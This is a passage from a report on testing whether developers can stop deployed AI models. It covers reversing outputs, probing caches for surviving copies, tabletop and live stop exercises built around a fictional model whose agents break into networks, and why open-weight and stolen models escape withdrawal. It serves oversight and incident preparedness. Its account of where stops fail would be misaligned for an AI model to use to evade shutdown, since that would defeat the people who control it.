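| Changed records | Reverse each change, using a log of the old values | Decisions that people made from the wrong values |
| Sent emails | Send a correction to every recipient | Anything the recipients did before it arrived |

Restoring yesterday's database would quickly reverse changed records, but it would also erase the correct changes staff made since then.

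If the stop claim included these outputs, no test could confirm it, because nobody can search every recipient's inbox. Including them would also suggest that a company should undo everything the model ever did, when most of its work may be sound. For example, a court order to withdraw a model is not a reason to rewrite a year of working software. Still, someone worried about harm has good reason to want these outputs included. If the model has published the wrong dose of a medicine, the page is as dangerous after the stop as before it.

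The developer should therefore state that the stop claim doesn't cover these outputs, and whoever deployed the model should make a separate claim about correcting them. The agency might claim that within 24 hours it can list every booking change, email and page that model X produced in the past week, and reverse or correct any of them. Testers could check this by choosing 20 outputs at random and timing how long staff take to find and correct them. The agency can list the model's outputs only if it recorded, at the time, which model produced each one.

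Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions and correct records before restarting a system, because a restart could let unresolved problems continue. The stop boundary should include all of an agent's unfinished work, including any output that keeps acting, such as a script the agent installed to cancel unpaid bookings every night.

### Looking for leftovers

Testers are unlikely to find many leftover copies through the developer's own dashboard, because most are on other companies' computers. They can instead send probes from outside the developer's network, plant marked responses, and examine partners' logs.

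Outside probes are worth sending even to the developer's own interface. In June, one outside tester still had access to Fable 5 more than an hour after Anthropic announced its suspension. Testers can send a new question to check whether a server still runs the model, and repeat an old one to check whether a cache still holds the answer. The new question should contain something unpredictable, such as two random numbers to multiply, because a gateway that matches similar questions may otherwise return an old answer.

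Labels on the response help distinguish cached replies from new ones. Cloudflare's gateway marks each response as a "HIT" or a "MISS". Web caches that follow the standard add the copy's age, but a missing age does not prove that the reply came from the original server. Test requests miss caches that serve only other customers' accounts and content-network servers in places where nobody is testing. They also miss finished batches and documents that people have already downloaded.

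**Marked responses.** In the minutes before the stop, a tester asks model X once a minute to include a new random phrase, such as "copper heron 4471", in its answer. If one of the phrases turns up after the stop, a copy of that answer survived, and the phrase shows when the model produced it. A replacement model could not guess the phrase, though it might repeat one from a saved conversation.

Searching for a marked phrase finds only copies of the answers in which testers planted it. A customer's software may translate or summarize one of those answers and lose the phrase. If testers don't find the phrase, their searches may not have reached the right cache.

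Partners' logs can cover real customers whose accounts testers cannot use. The airline's records, for example, would show booking changes after the stop even if its system never contacted the token's issuer. But a log that a company keeps for billing may omit saved answers. When OpenRouter's *response caching* returns a saved answer to a repeated request, that request shows zero usage, no charge and a new identification number. Someone who searched the bills for activity after the stop, or looked for the original answer's number, would miss it. Testers therefore need the cache's log of hits, with its clock checked against the one used to time the stop command.

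## What tabletop exercises show that live tests do not, and the reverse

Most stop drills begin with an engineer who already has an order to stop the model. Such a drill would probably have missed most of the delay in June, when, more than three hours after the government's directive, Anthropic announced that it had suspended Fable 5.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an emergency without operating the real systems. The exercise can cover the hours before the stop command, costs little, and does not interrupt customers' work. But it does not test whether the systems would do what the participants expect.

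### Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers tabletop exercises in Special Publication 800-84, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). The guide uses the word "test" only for systems. A test checks whether equipment works, for example by cutting the power to a server. An exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether a plan would work and whether the people with roles in it would cope.

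The NIST guide covers exercises within a single organization. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains, also covers exercises that involve many agencies and companies, so it better suits an AI service sold through several clouds. The table combines the definitions in the NIST guide and the *HSEEP manual* (2020).

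| Type | What participants do | Example for model X |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss their roles and decisions in a meeting, without deploying equipment | Managers and engineers talk through an emergency stop |
| Functional | Do their jobs in real time in a simulated setting, usually without moving real resources | The engineer on duty receives an alert, phones for approval and sends the stop command to a duplicate of the service |
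| Full-scale | Respond in real time with real staff and equipment, often from several organizations | The developer and its three cloud partners call in their night staff and withdraw a little-used version everywhere |

Grance and colleagues use "full-scale exercise" to mean an exercise of a whole plan. Staff can carry out a whole plan on a version that few customers use, so a full-scale exercise does not require a full live stop. HSEEP also has a narrower type, the drill, which checks one function in one organization. Model X's old Wednesday drill fits that definition.

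Grance and colleagues advise organizations to hold a tabletop before a functional exercise, so that staff know their roles. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13*, on dam safety, schedules a tabletop every year and a functional exercise every four years. It describes the tabletop as a low-stress event with little attention to real time, while a functional exercise puts participants under time pressure and leaves little room for discussion.

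### How a tabletop works

A small team starts planning at least a month before the exercise, or three months if it is complex. It chooses the objectives, such as checking that the plan names someone who can order a stop at any hour. It also decides beforehand what the notes should record, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the result.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes the emergency and asks participants what they would do, while a data collector takes notes. Grance and colleagues recommend a short scenario, because participants tend to spend their time picking apart a long one, and suggest seating people away from their teammates to encourage independent thinking. The session usually lasts two to eight hours.

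In a basic tabletop, the scenario stays the same. In a more advanced one, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, participants receive scripted messages, called injects, that change the situation, and the story takes account of their decisions. One inject in the NIST guide, written for functional exercises, is a report that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late.

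Grance and colleagues say that senior managers and operational staff should first hold separate exercises, then a joint one to check how they coordinate. The joint exercise matters most for a stop, because the order has to pass from managers to engineers.

Immediately after the exercise, the facilitator asks participants what went well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The organizers then write an after-action report with recommendations, and the person in charge of the plan can assign the corrections. HSEEP advises telling participants that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment. The organizers learn more from an engineer who admits to not knowing whom to call than from one who guesses.

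### Stopping model X on a holiday weekend

Suppose a developer sells model X through its own interface and through clouds A, B and C. It gathers ten people for a tabletop exercise, three representing the clouds and seven from its own staff. The seven are the engineer on duty, the head of security, a lawyer, the deputy chief executive, and the managers for cloud partners, customer support and the press. The developer deliberately leaves out the chief executive.

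The facilitator announces that it is 7:40 am on the Sunday of a three-day weekend. A security firm has sent evidence that agents running on model X are breaking into other companies' networks, and the engineer on duty has confirmed two cases. Further messages follow.

| Time in the scenario | New information | Question for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 am | The chief executive is on a nine-hour flight | Who may order a stop? |
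| 8:30 am | The usual contact at cloud B has sent an automatic reply: back on Tuesday | Who can reach each cloud partner today? |
| 8:50 am | A hospital calls to ask whether its note-taking tool is safe to use | Which customers need a warning? |
| 9:10 am | A journalist asks whether model X is still running | Who writes the notice, and what can it say? |
| 2:00 pm | Engineers think they have fixed the problem, and the largest customer wants the model back | Who may restart it, and on what evidence? |

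Under the plan, the chief executive approves a full stop. The deputy assumes this power passes to a deputy, but the lawyer recalls a delegation that covers only spending, and nobody can produce a document that settles the question.

The group also has to decide whether a full stop is justified. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for restricting AI models after release, lists milder measures. A developer can block particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove features or forbid certain uses. The framework recommends settling in advance who decides and what triggers each measure.

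Two years later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, still found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should set off an emergency response. The facilitator can test model X's threshold by asking everyone to write down, before any discussion, whether the evidence justifies a full stop. If four of the developer's seven staff write yes and three write no, the plan's wording is too vague to use in a real incident.

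A similar check would work in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services, issued there in September 2025, sort incidents into four severity levels. Participants could grade the same scenario separately and compare their answers.

The deputy decides to stop the model everywhere, accepting the risk that this exceeds a deputy's powers. The partnerships manager has mobile numbers for clouds A and C. Cloud B's representative explains that its emergency desk is open all weekend but accepts withdrawal requests only from people on an approved list. The only person listed for the developer left the company in March. A scheduled drill would probably not reveal this, because engineers at both companies would have arranged it weeks earlier through their usual contacts.

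The hospital that called uses software built on model X to summarize overnight notes for its nurses. The software's maker buys the model through cloud C, so the hospital does not appear in the developer's customer records. Cloud C's representative can look up the software maker but doesn't know which hospitals it serves.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional incident in which a developer limits use of its model but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. The developer contacts other safety-critical customers about switching to another system. The same policy for model X would put the exempt customers outside the stop boundary. An exemption would also be dangerous if attackers were using a hospital's account.

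The group therefore has to weigh two harms. A power company that schedules repair crews with model X might need an hour to return to manual scheduling, and the agents could break into more networks during that hour. The developer could stop most customers at once and give a short list of others a fixed deadline, but only if the list exists before Sunday.

The press manager offers to draft a notice, and the lawyer wants to approve it. To avoid announcing success too early, as Anthropic did in June, the notice should give the time of the order and describe the withdrawal as under way until test requests confirm that it has finished.

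Regulators may need a separate report. Zhang and colleagues explain that California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the hospital's software creates such a risk and the 24 hours start at 7:40 on Sunday morning, the report is due on the public holiday. Whoever files it needs to be on call, with the necessary forms and passwords at home.

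**The restart.** By two in the afternoon, the customer's complaints are more visible than the danger. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for catastrophic incidents, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the earlier conditions. In the fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer keeps its limit for several months while it identifies the attackers and adds tracking.

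Model X's group could agree that a restart requires a known cause, a tested repair and the approval of someone who has no responsibility for sales. It should also decide whether all three clouds restart together. If the developer restores one cloud first, it can check whether the problem returns before restoring the others.

### Findings and assumptions

The discussion produces two kinds of statement, and the after-action report should keep them apart.

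| Statement in the meeting | What the developer has learned |
|---|---|
| "I can't find anything that lets the deputy order a stop" | The staff on duty cannot establish who has authority |
| "Our person on B's approved list left in March" | A contact is wrong |
| "We had never heard of that hospital" | The customer list has a gap |
| "Then we revoke the keys" | Someone believes that this step exists |
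| "Cloud A will have it down in twenty minutes" | Someone expects this time, which nobody has measured |

The top three are real evidence because the missing item is a document, a name or an entry in a list, and people in the meeting can see directly that it is missing. They could still be mistaken. If the lawyer finds a valid delegation on Tuesday, the deputy had the authority all along. But the plan still needs a correction, because the people on duty could not find the delegation when they needed it.

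In a tabletop exercise, an engineer can say they would revoke the keys, but nobody revokes them. The facilitator can learn more by asking which keys, who may revoke them at that hour, how long it takes and how anyone would know it had worked. If the engineer replies that the keys belong to customers and that only a colleague on vacation has permission to revoke them, the facilitator has found a problem with the plan. If the engineer answers every question confidently, the developer has a good list of things to check in a live drill.

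Organizers can check some statements during the meeting. When the partnerships manager reads out the number of cloud B's emergency desk, the data collector can dial it. The call goes beyond a pure tabletop exercise, but it takes only a minute. Grance and colleagues describe a similar test of whether staff can work through a telephone call list within a set time.

A tabletop exercise that finds no problems is weak evidence that the stop plan will work. If the plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working, the whole plan works only about 60 percent of the time. A group that discusses the steps one at a time will find each of them plausible, and may become far more than 60 percent confident in the plan.

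### Tabletops on AI incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated cybersecurity incident. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), the participants included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the FBI and the National Security Agency.

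The participants were a promising group for examining how to stop a model. OpenAI would have to order the withdrawal of its own models, Microsoft and Amazon run clouds that resell models, and the agencies might bring the warning. But with 50 people in a four-hour meeting, each would have had less than five minutes to speak on average, even if no time went to introducing the scenario or leading the discussion. A meeting of that size can establish who should talk to whom, but it leaves little time to examine how any one company would stop a model.

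CISA did not disclose the incident it simulated. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) describes this as standard practice for tabletops. Clayton Romans, an associate director at CISA, told Axios that the exercise explored current threats. Secrecy is reasonable if the scenario exposed weaknesses attackers could use. But outsiders cannot tell whether participants ever had to decide to withdraw a model, so the exercise cannot support a claim about stopping one.

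The organizers wanted the results to shape a playbook for AI incident response, which CISA planned to release at the end of 2024. They intended to test it in a second tabletop, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records two exercises. A second discussion can reveal that a playbook is unclear or leaves out an agency, but someone has to call the listed contacts to find out whether they answer at night.

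These were exercises in cooperation between organizations, and they do not replace a developer's own exercises. Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that AI developers set clear rules for escalating a warning to more senior people and test those rules with regular exercises. A developer that follows this advice could let outsiders judge its exercises without revealing a weakness by publishing the type of scenario, the participants' job titles, the number of findings and how many it has corrected.

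### Faults that only one method finds

A live technical test starts after the decision to stop, so the engineers who run it already have permission. It cannot reveal that the trigger is vague, that two executives each expect the other to decide, or that the lawyer would spend three hours on the contracts. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to secure customers' agreement to such restrictions in advance by contract. A tabletop can expose a missing clause when the lawyer reads the contract with cloud C. A live test would miss it because the stop command works whatever the contract allows.

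Tabletop exercises can also cover events that nobody could stage. A facilitator can announce that cloud A refuses to withdraw the model, that a government forbids the stop, or that the attacker controls the account that sends the stop command. Gruetzemacher's measures for the worst incidents include shutting down national networks and electricity supplies. Governments will not switch off a power grid for practice, so they have to rehearse that decision mostly through discussion and simulation.

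Gruetzemacher's framework treats automatic measures separately. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers that people set up in advance and that act without waiting for a decision, like the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. Engineers can test such a breaker live, but a tabletop exercise would still help settle who chose its limit and who may reset it.

Live tests find faults that none of the participants know about, such as the login failure in Google's earthquake drill. Cloudflare's engineers did not know that their kill switch would fail on one type of rule, so in a tabletop exercise they would have described it as working.

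One exercise can reveal both kinds of fault if it starts early enough. An unannounced functional exercise that begins with a monitoring alert tests the decision, the phone calls and the stop command in sequence. However, its organizers have to follow one scenario, while participants in a tabletop can go back and discuss what would have changed if the deputy had also been away.

### Is a tabletop enough?

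The argument for relying on tabletops is that a full live stop could leave hospitals without their software. If monthly drills show that the stop command works in every region, and version drills show that the clouds can withdraw a model, the developer already has evidence about the mechanism. A tabletop adds evidence about authority, contacts and customers. Together, the drills and the tabletop cover most of the steps from warning to refusal without interrupting service to hospitals.

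This argument is sound, but it leaves out the handover from the people who decide on a stop to the system that carries it out. In the tabletop, the deputy said "stop it" and the engineer nodded, but a worldwide stop may need a second approver with a physical security key, and that key may be in a locked office. The tabletop ended before anyone needed the key, and the regional drills didn't need it because stopping one region takes only one approver. The developer can test the handover with a functional exercise in which the deputy gives the order from home and the engineer sends the worldwide command to the duplicate service.

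The argument against tabletop exercises is that they create false assurance. The people who wrote the plan often choose the scenario, and can easily pick one the plan handles well. Participants describe how the procedure should work. Nobody fails, because the exercise is no-fault, and directors or regulators who later read a report of a "successful exercise" may assume that it included an actual stop.

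According to Grance and colleagues, US federal agencies must exercise or test their contingency plans at least once a year under NIST's security requirements. An agency could apparently comply for years with tabletop discussions alone, without ever running a live test. An overseer of AI developers could avoid this by asking for evidence from tabletops and live tests separately, with the date of the most recent of each.

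Better design reduces the risk of false assurance. An outsider can write the scenario, and the organizers can exclude key people without warning. They can also turn part of the tabletop into what HSEEP calls a game, in which two or more teams often compete and the consequences can depend on their decisions. One team could play the attackers who control model X's agents, responding to each restriction the developer announces. If the developer's team blocks 50 accounts, the attackers might say they have moved to 50 others. The developer's team would then have to defend its milder measure against an opponent rather than the facilitator's script.

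### Comparing the discussion with a live drill

A developer can measure how far off its tabletop estimates are. During the tabletop, the data collector records how long participants expect each step to take. Some weeks later, without notice, the organizers run the same steps as a functional exercise at night and time them. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Expected at the tabletop | Measured at night |
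|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who may order the stop | 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Find and send the command | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| New requests fail on the developer's interface | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Reach cloud B's emergency desk and have the request accepted | 10 minutes | 48 minutes |
| **Total, if each step waits for the one before** | **18 minutes** | **77 minutes** |

Here the automated step took as long as expected, but the steps that depend on people took two to five times as long. One such result could be chance. If the measured total were longer than expected in all six of six comparisons, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since six coin tosses all come up heads only about 1.6 percent of the time.

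The comparison will be misleading if the same people take part in both exercises within a few days. They will remember whom to call, so the night drill will go better than a real emergency would. The organizers should therefore use a different shift, or wait until staff have had time to forget. They should record faults as well as times, and note whether the tabletop, the drill or both revealed each fault. If the two exercises reveal mostly different faults, the developer has evidence from its own operations that neither can replace the other.

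The group can then use the measured times in its next tabletop. If it expects to stop everything in 18 minutes, it may decide to wait and stop all four interfaces together. If it knows that cloud B alone takes 48 minutes, it may cut off the developer's own interface first, have someone call B before the deputy has finished deciding, and ask B for a faster procedure before the next holiday weekend.

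## Open-weight releases and derivatives: where a developer's stop ends

The developer can ask cloud B to withdraw model X because cloud B has a contract, an emergency desk and control of its own servers. Suppose the developer has also published the weights of a smaller model, model Y, on Hugging Face for anyone to download and run. Six months later, it discovers a serious fault in model Y. It can switch off its own interface to it in a minute and delete the files from its Hugging Face page, but every copy that people have already downloaded will keep working.

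### Why a downloaded model keeps running

A stop withholds something the machine needs, such as the current that holds the furnace valve open or the servers that compute model X's answers. Model Y is a set of numbers that ordinary software uses to compute answers. A computer with both the numbers and the software can run the model without an internet connection, so the developer has nothing to withhold.

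If the developer published model Y with a program that checks online for permission before each answer, a user could avoid the check by running the same weights in a different program. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes models that run only on specific hardware, but rates the idea's technological readiness as low, which on its scale means that no working prototype exists.

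The developer can't force a repair on users either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Even if Model Y's developer published a corrected version the next day, the faulty one would stay in use wherever nobody replaced it.

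### One release, followed outward

Model Y's files start on one page. Within days, other people have copied and altered them.

| Copy or descendant of model Y | Who could still stop it | Can anyone identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original files on a hub | The developer and the hub | Yes, by name and exact contents |
| Mirrors on other pages and sites | Each uploader and site | Yes, if someone looks there, because the contents match |
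| Compressed versions | Each uploader and site | Usually by name; the contents no longer match |
| Fine-tuned versions | Each uploader and site | By their labels, or by testing the model |
| Merges with other models | Each uploader and site | Partly; a label may leave out a parent |
| Services that sell access to it | Each hosting company | By the advertised name; outsiders can't inspect the servers |
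| Copies on private machines | The owner of the machine | No, unless the owner reveals it |
| Models trained on its outputs | Whoever holds the new model | Rarely |

A hub can recognize an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and block any upload with the same code. This check misses compressed copies. Compression stores each of the model's numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and this changes the hash.

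These altered copies can attract more downloads than the original. *Darwin Family* (2026), which describes a group of models made by merging others, reports about 33,000 downloads from the developers' own pages by April 22, 2026, and about 63,600 of versions repackaged by others. Deleting the official pages would have removed the source of only about a third of these downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of all downloads on its site rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, and that many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute companies' models.

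Someone who fine-tunes model Y, by training it further on new examples, can label Y as the parent on the new model's page. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts derivatives by this label, so its count for Y misses any derivative whose uploader omits the label or names the wrong parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, also relies on the descriptive data on each model's page.

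Without a label showing which model another was made from, researchers have to compare the models directly. *Witness Overlap* (2026) is about tracing descent within families of open models. Its language-model test set has 16 original models and 160 descendants made by further training, and the largest originals have about 8 billion parameters. A method that succeeded on these would still need testing on merges, heavily compressed copies and models many times larger.

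Derivatives can also be made from other derivatives. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, about 7 percent of downloads went to models two or more steps removed from an original. If one person fine-tunes model Y, a second merges the result with another model and a third compresses the merged model, Y's developer may never have heard of any of these people.

A model trained on another model's outputs need not contain any of that model's weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million downloads of R1 by May 23, 2026, and 24.7 million of one of the smaller models, built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. If DeepSeek withdrew R1 completely, that smaller model would be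 unaffected.

Closed models can have such descendants too. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, but people could keep using models already trained on those examples.

### How many copies there are

On August 14, 2026, Hugging Face published a count of downloads and derivatives on its site. The table combines figures from that count as reported by The Next Web (*Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*), Rai (*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026), and Constellation Research.

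| Developer | Downloads in 2026 | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

Meta's derivatives are an estimate from the report's statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many.

Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Lambert and Brand exclude models with five or fewer downloads and copies that people have only repackaged to run on their own computers. That makes sense for measuring which models developers build on, but someone trying to withdraw a model would need to find those repackaged copies.

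Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies are running. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests that may fetch the same model many times a day. But a company can also download a model once and run it on thousands of servers. Other hubs, such as China's ModelScope, keep separate counts.

Downloads are also concentrated, with the 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, about 0.01 percent of the total, accounting for 49.6 percent of downloads. A hub could therefore cut off much of the supply of a model family within minutes by removing its few most popular pages. The remaining pages would take longer to find, and new ones would appear in the meantime. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so roughly 1,300 to 1,500 more would appear during a week-long search.

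### What stayed available after earlier withdrawals

In February 2023, Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another. Meta sent removal requests to websites, but a torrent has no central page to delete. Within weeks, programmers had published software that ran the model on a laptop. That July, Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

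Even a quick withdrawal can come too late to stop copies of a model from spreading. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing it, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the model and uploaded copies elsewhere.

Runway, a company that makes AI tools for images and video, deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it that lacked safeguards, because a dataset used in its training contained images of child sexual abuse. The deletion stopped programs that fetched the model from Runway's page, but only until their users pointed them to another copy. One copy appeared on Hugging Face itself, on a page labelled as a mirror.

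A more recent removal involved altered copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that models stripped of their built-in safeguards had been repackaged by other people an average of 2.4 times each, so removing any one page leaves other copies available. One account with 936 repackaged copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, though the study does not report who removed it. Those copies made up 11 percent of the repackaged versions the researchers had counted, and the rest were on other accounts.

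In each case, the withdrawal ended one source and left others. None of these companies had promised to stop every copy, so strictly speaking these were removals from named places, not failed stops. Runway's succeeded as a removal.

### What a takedown test can measure

Removing open weights from named places is still useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can obtain copies that others have stored or re-uploaded. A developer can test how quickly and thoroughly the weights are removed.

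To measure time to removal, the developer uploads a small, harmless model to four hubs, asks each hub to remove it through its ordinary emergency channel, and times the response. Testers then try the files' direct addresses, because a hub might hide a page but leave its files available. They also try to upload the same files from a new account to see if the hub blocks them. The developer can also ask each company that sells access to model Y to withdraw an old version, and the developer can then send test requests until the company refuses them.

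Finding derivatives needs a different test. Volunteers could upload 50 variants of the harmless model, 25 with a correct label and 25 without, and the developer's search team would have a day to find them. If the team found all 25 labelled variants and 16 of the others, the overall rate would be 82 percent, but the 64 percent for unlabelled variants would be a better guide to how the team would do against someone hiding a copy.

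The developer can also estimate how many real derivatives it has missed. Suppose two teams search separately. Team A finds 800, team B finds 600, and 480 appear on both lists. Team A found 80 percent of team B's list, so its 800 are probably about 80 percent of all derivatives, which puts the total at about 1,000. Together the teams found 920, so they missed about 80. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams search by label, both will miss the unlabelled copies, and the estimate will be too low.

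With these results, the developer could claim, for example, that within 24 hours of a request, four named hubs refuse downloads of model Y and of every derivative on a published list, ten named hosting companies refuse requests for model Y, and all of them keep refusing for 30 days. Outsiders could check every part of this claim.

No test can support the claim that no copy of model Y is running. A search can cover public pages and services, but a copy on a private computer can run without sending anything a searcher could detect. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect signals, such as abuse of similar hosted models, technical checks on publicly hosted derivatives and shared warnings between organizations. These can reveal a kind of misuse, but the framework concedes that they leave a gap in visibility.

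### A 99 percent takedown

Suppose people have kept 300,000 copies of model Y and its derivatives on private machines, another 2,000 are on public pages, and 100 companies each sell access to a copy. The table compares two outcomes, using invented figures.

| Location | Copies before | Left if 99% disappear everywhere | Left if 99% disappear from public pages and hosts, and 10% from private machines |
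|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Hosting companies | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Private machines | 300,000 | 3,000 | 270,000 |
| **Total** | **302,100** | **3,021** | **270,021** |

The third column is very optimistic because it assumes that 297,000 people would delete a file at the developer's request. The fourth is more realistic but still assumes that 30,000 people would comply. In both cases, the developer could truthfully announce that it had removed 99 percent of public copies, even though the 1,980 pages removed held less than 1 percent of all copies.

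The number of private copies can also grow again. If each of the 20 remaining pages gets 30 downloads a day, and one downloader in ten keeps the model, there will be 60 new private copies a day. At that rate, the 3,000 private copies in the optimistic case would double in 50 days.

Whether 3,000 copies matter depends on the fault. If model Y gives bad advice about medicines, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people using it, so removing 99 percent of copies prevents most of it. If model Y can help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, one copy in an attacker's possession is enough to create that risk. People who keep their copies after a public warning are more likely than average to want the model for such an attack, so removing 99 percent of copies would reduce the danger by much less than 99 percent.

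### Proposed remedies

Most proposals try to prevent copies from spreading, to make them traceable, or to control the computers that run them.

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own interface, then gives the weights to selected partners, and publishes them only if nothing goes wrong. The first stage is fully reversible. The second is harder to reverse, because one recipient can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Barnett and colleagues judge the technology for controlling access and limiting open release to be ready today, but developers and users have reasons to want open release. Delaying publication also helps for only a limited time if other developers publish comparable models. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put leading open-weight models less than a year behind leading closed ones.

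Provenance marks would help people trace copies. A watermark adjusts a model's word choices as it writes, so a detector can later recognize the text. A fingerprint is a hidden trait in the model, such as a fixed, odd reply to a secret question. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that both are harder to maintain in open models than in models that run behind a company's own interface. Someone who runs an open model can switch off the watermarking software, and further training may weaken a fingerprint.

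Even a good fingerprint test could produce mostly false alarms when run on every model on a large hub. Hugging Face has more than 2 million public models. Suppose 1,000 of them descend from model Y, and the test recognizes 90 percent of descendants but wrongly flags 1 percent of other models. It would flag 900 descendants and about 20,000 unrelated models, so about 96 percent of its alarms would be false. The test would work better as a check on models already under suspicion. Even then, it could only help someone work out where to send a request, because it can't stop a copy.

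A license could include a recall term that requires everyone who uses the model to delete it on notice. Large companies would probably comply, since the developer could sue them. But the developer needs a way to contact users, and most hubs let people download many models without giving a name. Developers also can't add a recall term to copies that people already hold under a permissive license. The *Darwin Family* models, for example, use Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that downloads are shifting from licenses that allow any use to licenses with acceptable-use rules, so developers are willing to attach conditions. However, customers can accept a ban on certain uses more easily than a recall term.

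Controls on large computing sites would reach models that need such sites. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, or about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it well requires a server with several expensive processors. Governments could inspect the data centers that house most of these processors. Barnett and colleagues rate data center monitoring as technically ready but monitoring of consumer computers as low in readiness, and they hope to exempt consumer machines. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

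Controls on data centers would therefore cover the most capable open models but miss most copies of open models. Compression and better small models will move some dangerous abilities from data centers to laptops over time. Still, according to research Ansari cites, restricting open weights without also controlling hardware merely displaces the risk. An inspector would also need to be able to tell which model a server is running, and customers have good reasons to keep that private.

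Two other measures don't require finding copies. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Recent evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* suggests this is a sturdier protection against misuse of open models, though the report describes protections for such models as immature overall. The owners of banks, booking systems and other tools can also refuse an agent's credentials, whichever model it runs on. Ansari finds that controls on outside platforms can persist even when further training removes the controls inside a model.

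### Stolen weights

A developer whose closed model's weights are stolen is in the same position as one that published its weights. Barnett and colleagues treat leaked and published weights as one problem because both make it very difficult to prevent people from using a model.

Theft differs from open release in some respects. A thief has reason to keep the model private, so there may be one copy instead of 300,000, and the police could seize it if they found it. But the developer may not know about the theft. If someone had stolen the weights of Claude Fable 5 before June 12, Anthropic's suspension would have cut off every customer but not the thief.

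Any claim to have stopped a closed model completely assumes that nobody has taken the weights. A developer can support this assumption with access records and limits on how much data can leave its servers. It can also hire testers to try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, so the developer has to detect and stop the copying within that time. If the testers fail, the developer knows that the routes they tried are blocked now, but not whether somebody used one of them earlier.

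Every cloud partner that stores a model's weights is another place they could be stolen from. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework for withdrawing models to those whose access the developer controls, and they advise developers to deal carefully with partners that hold weights. Somani and colleagues want governments to help strengthen weight security. Barnett and colleagues rate its readiness as medium, meaning it needs significant work before developers can rely on it.

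### Is an off-switch the right test for open models?

Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, describes several benefits of publishing weights. Governments and public institutions can adapt a model to local data under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware, without depending on a foreign cloud provider. Openness about how a model works and was trained helps regulators examine it. Organizations that use only closed systems often pay more and have less freedom to adapt them.

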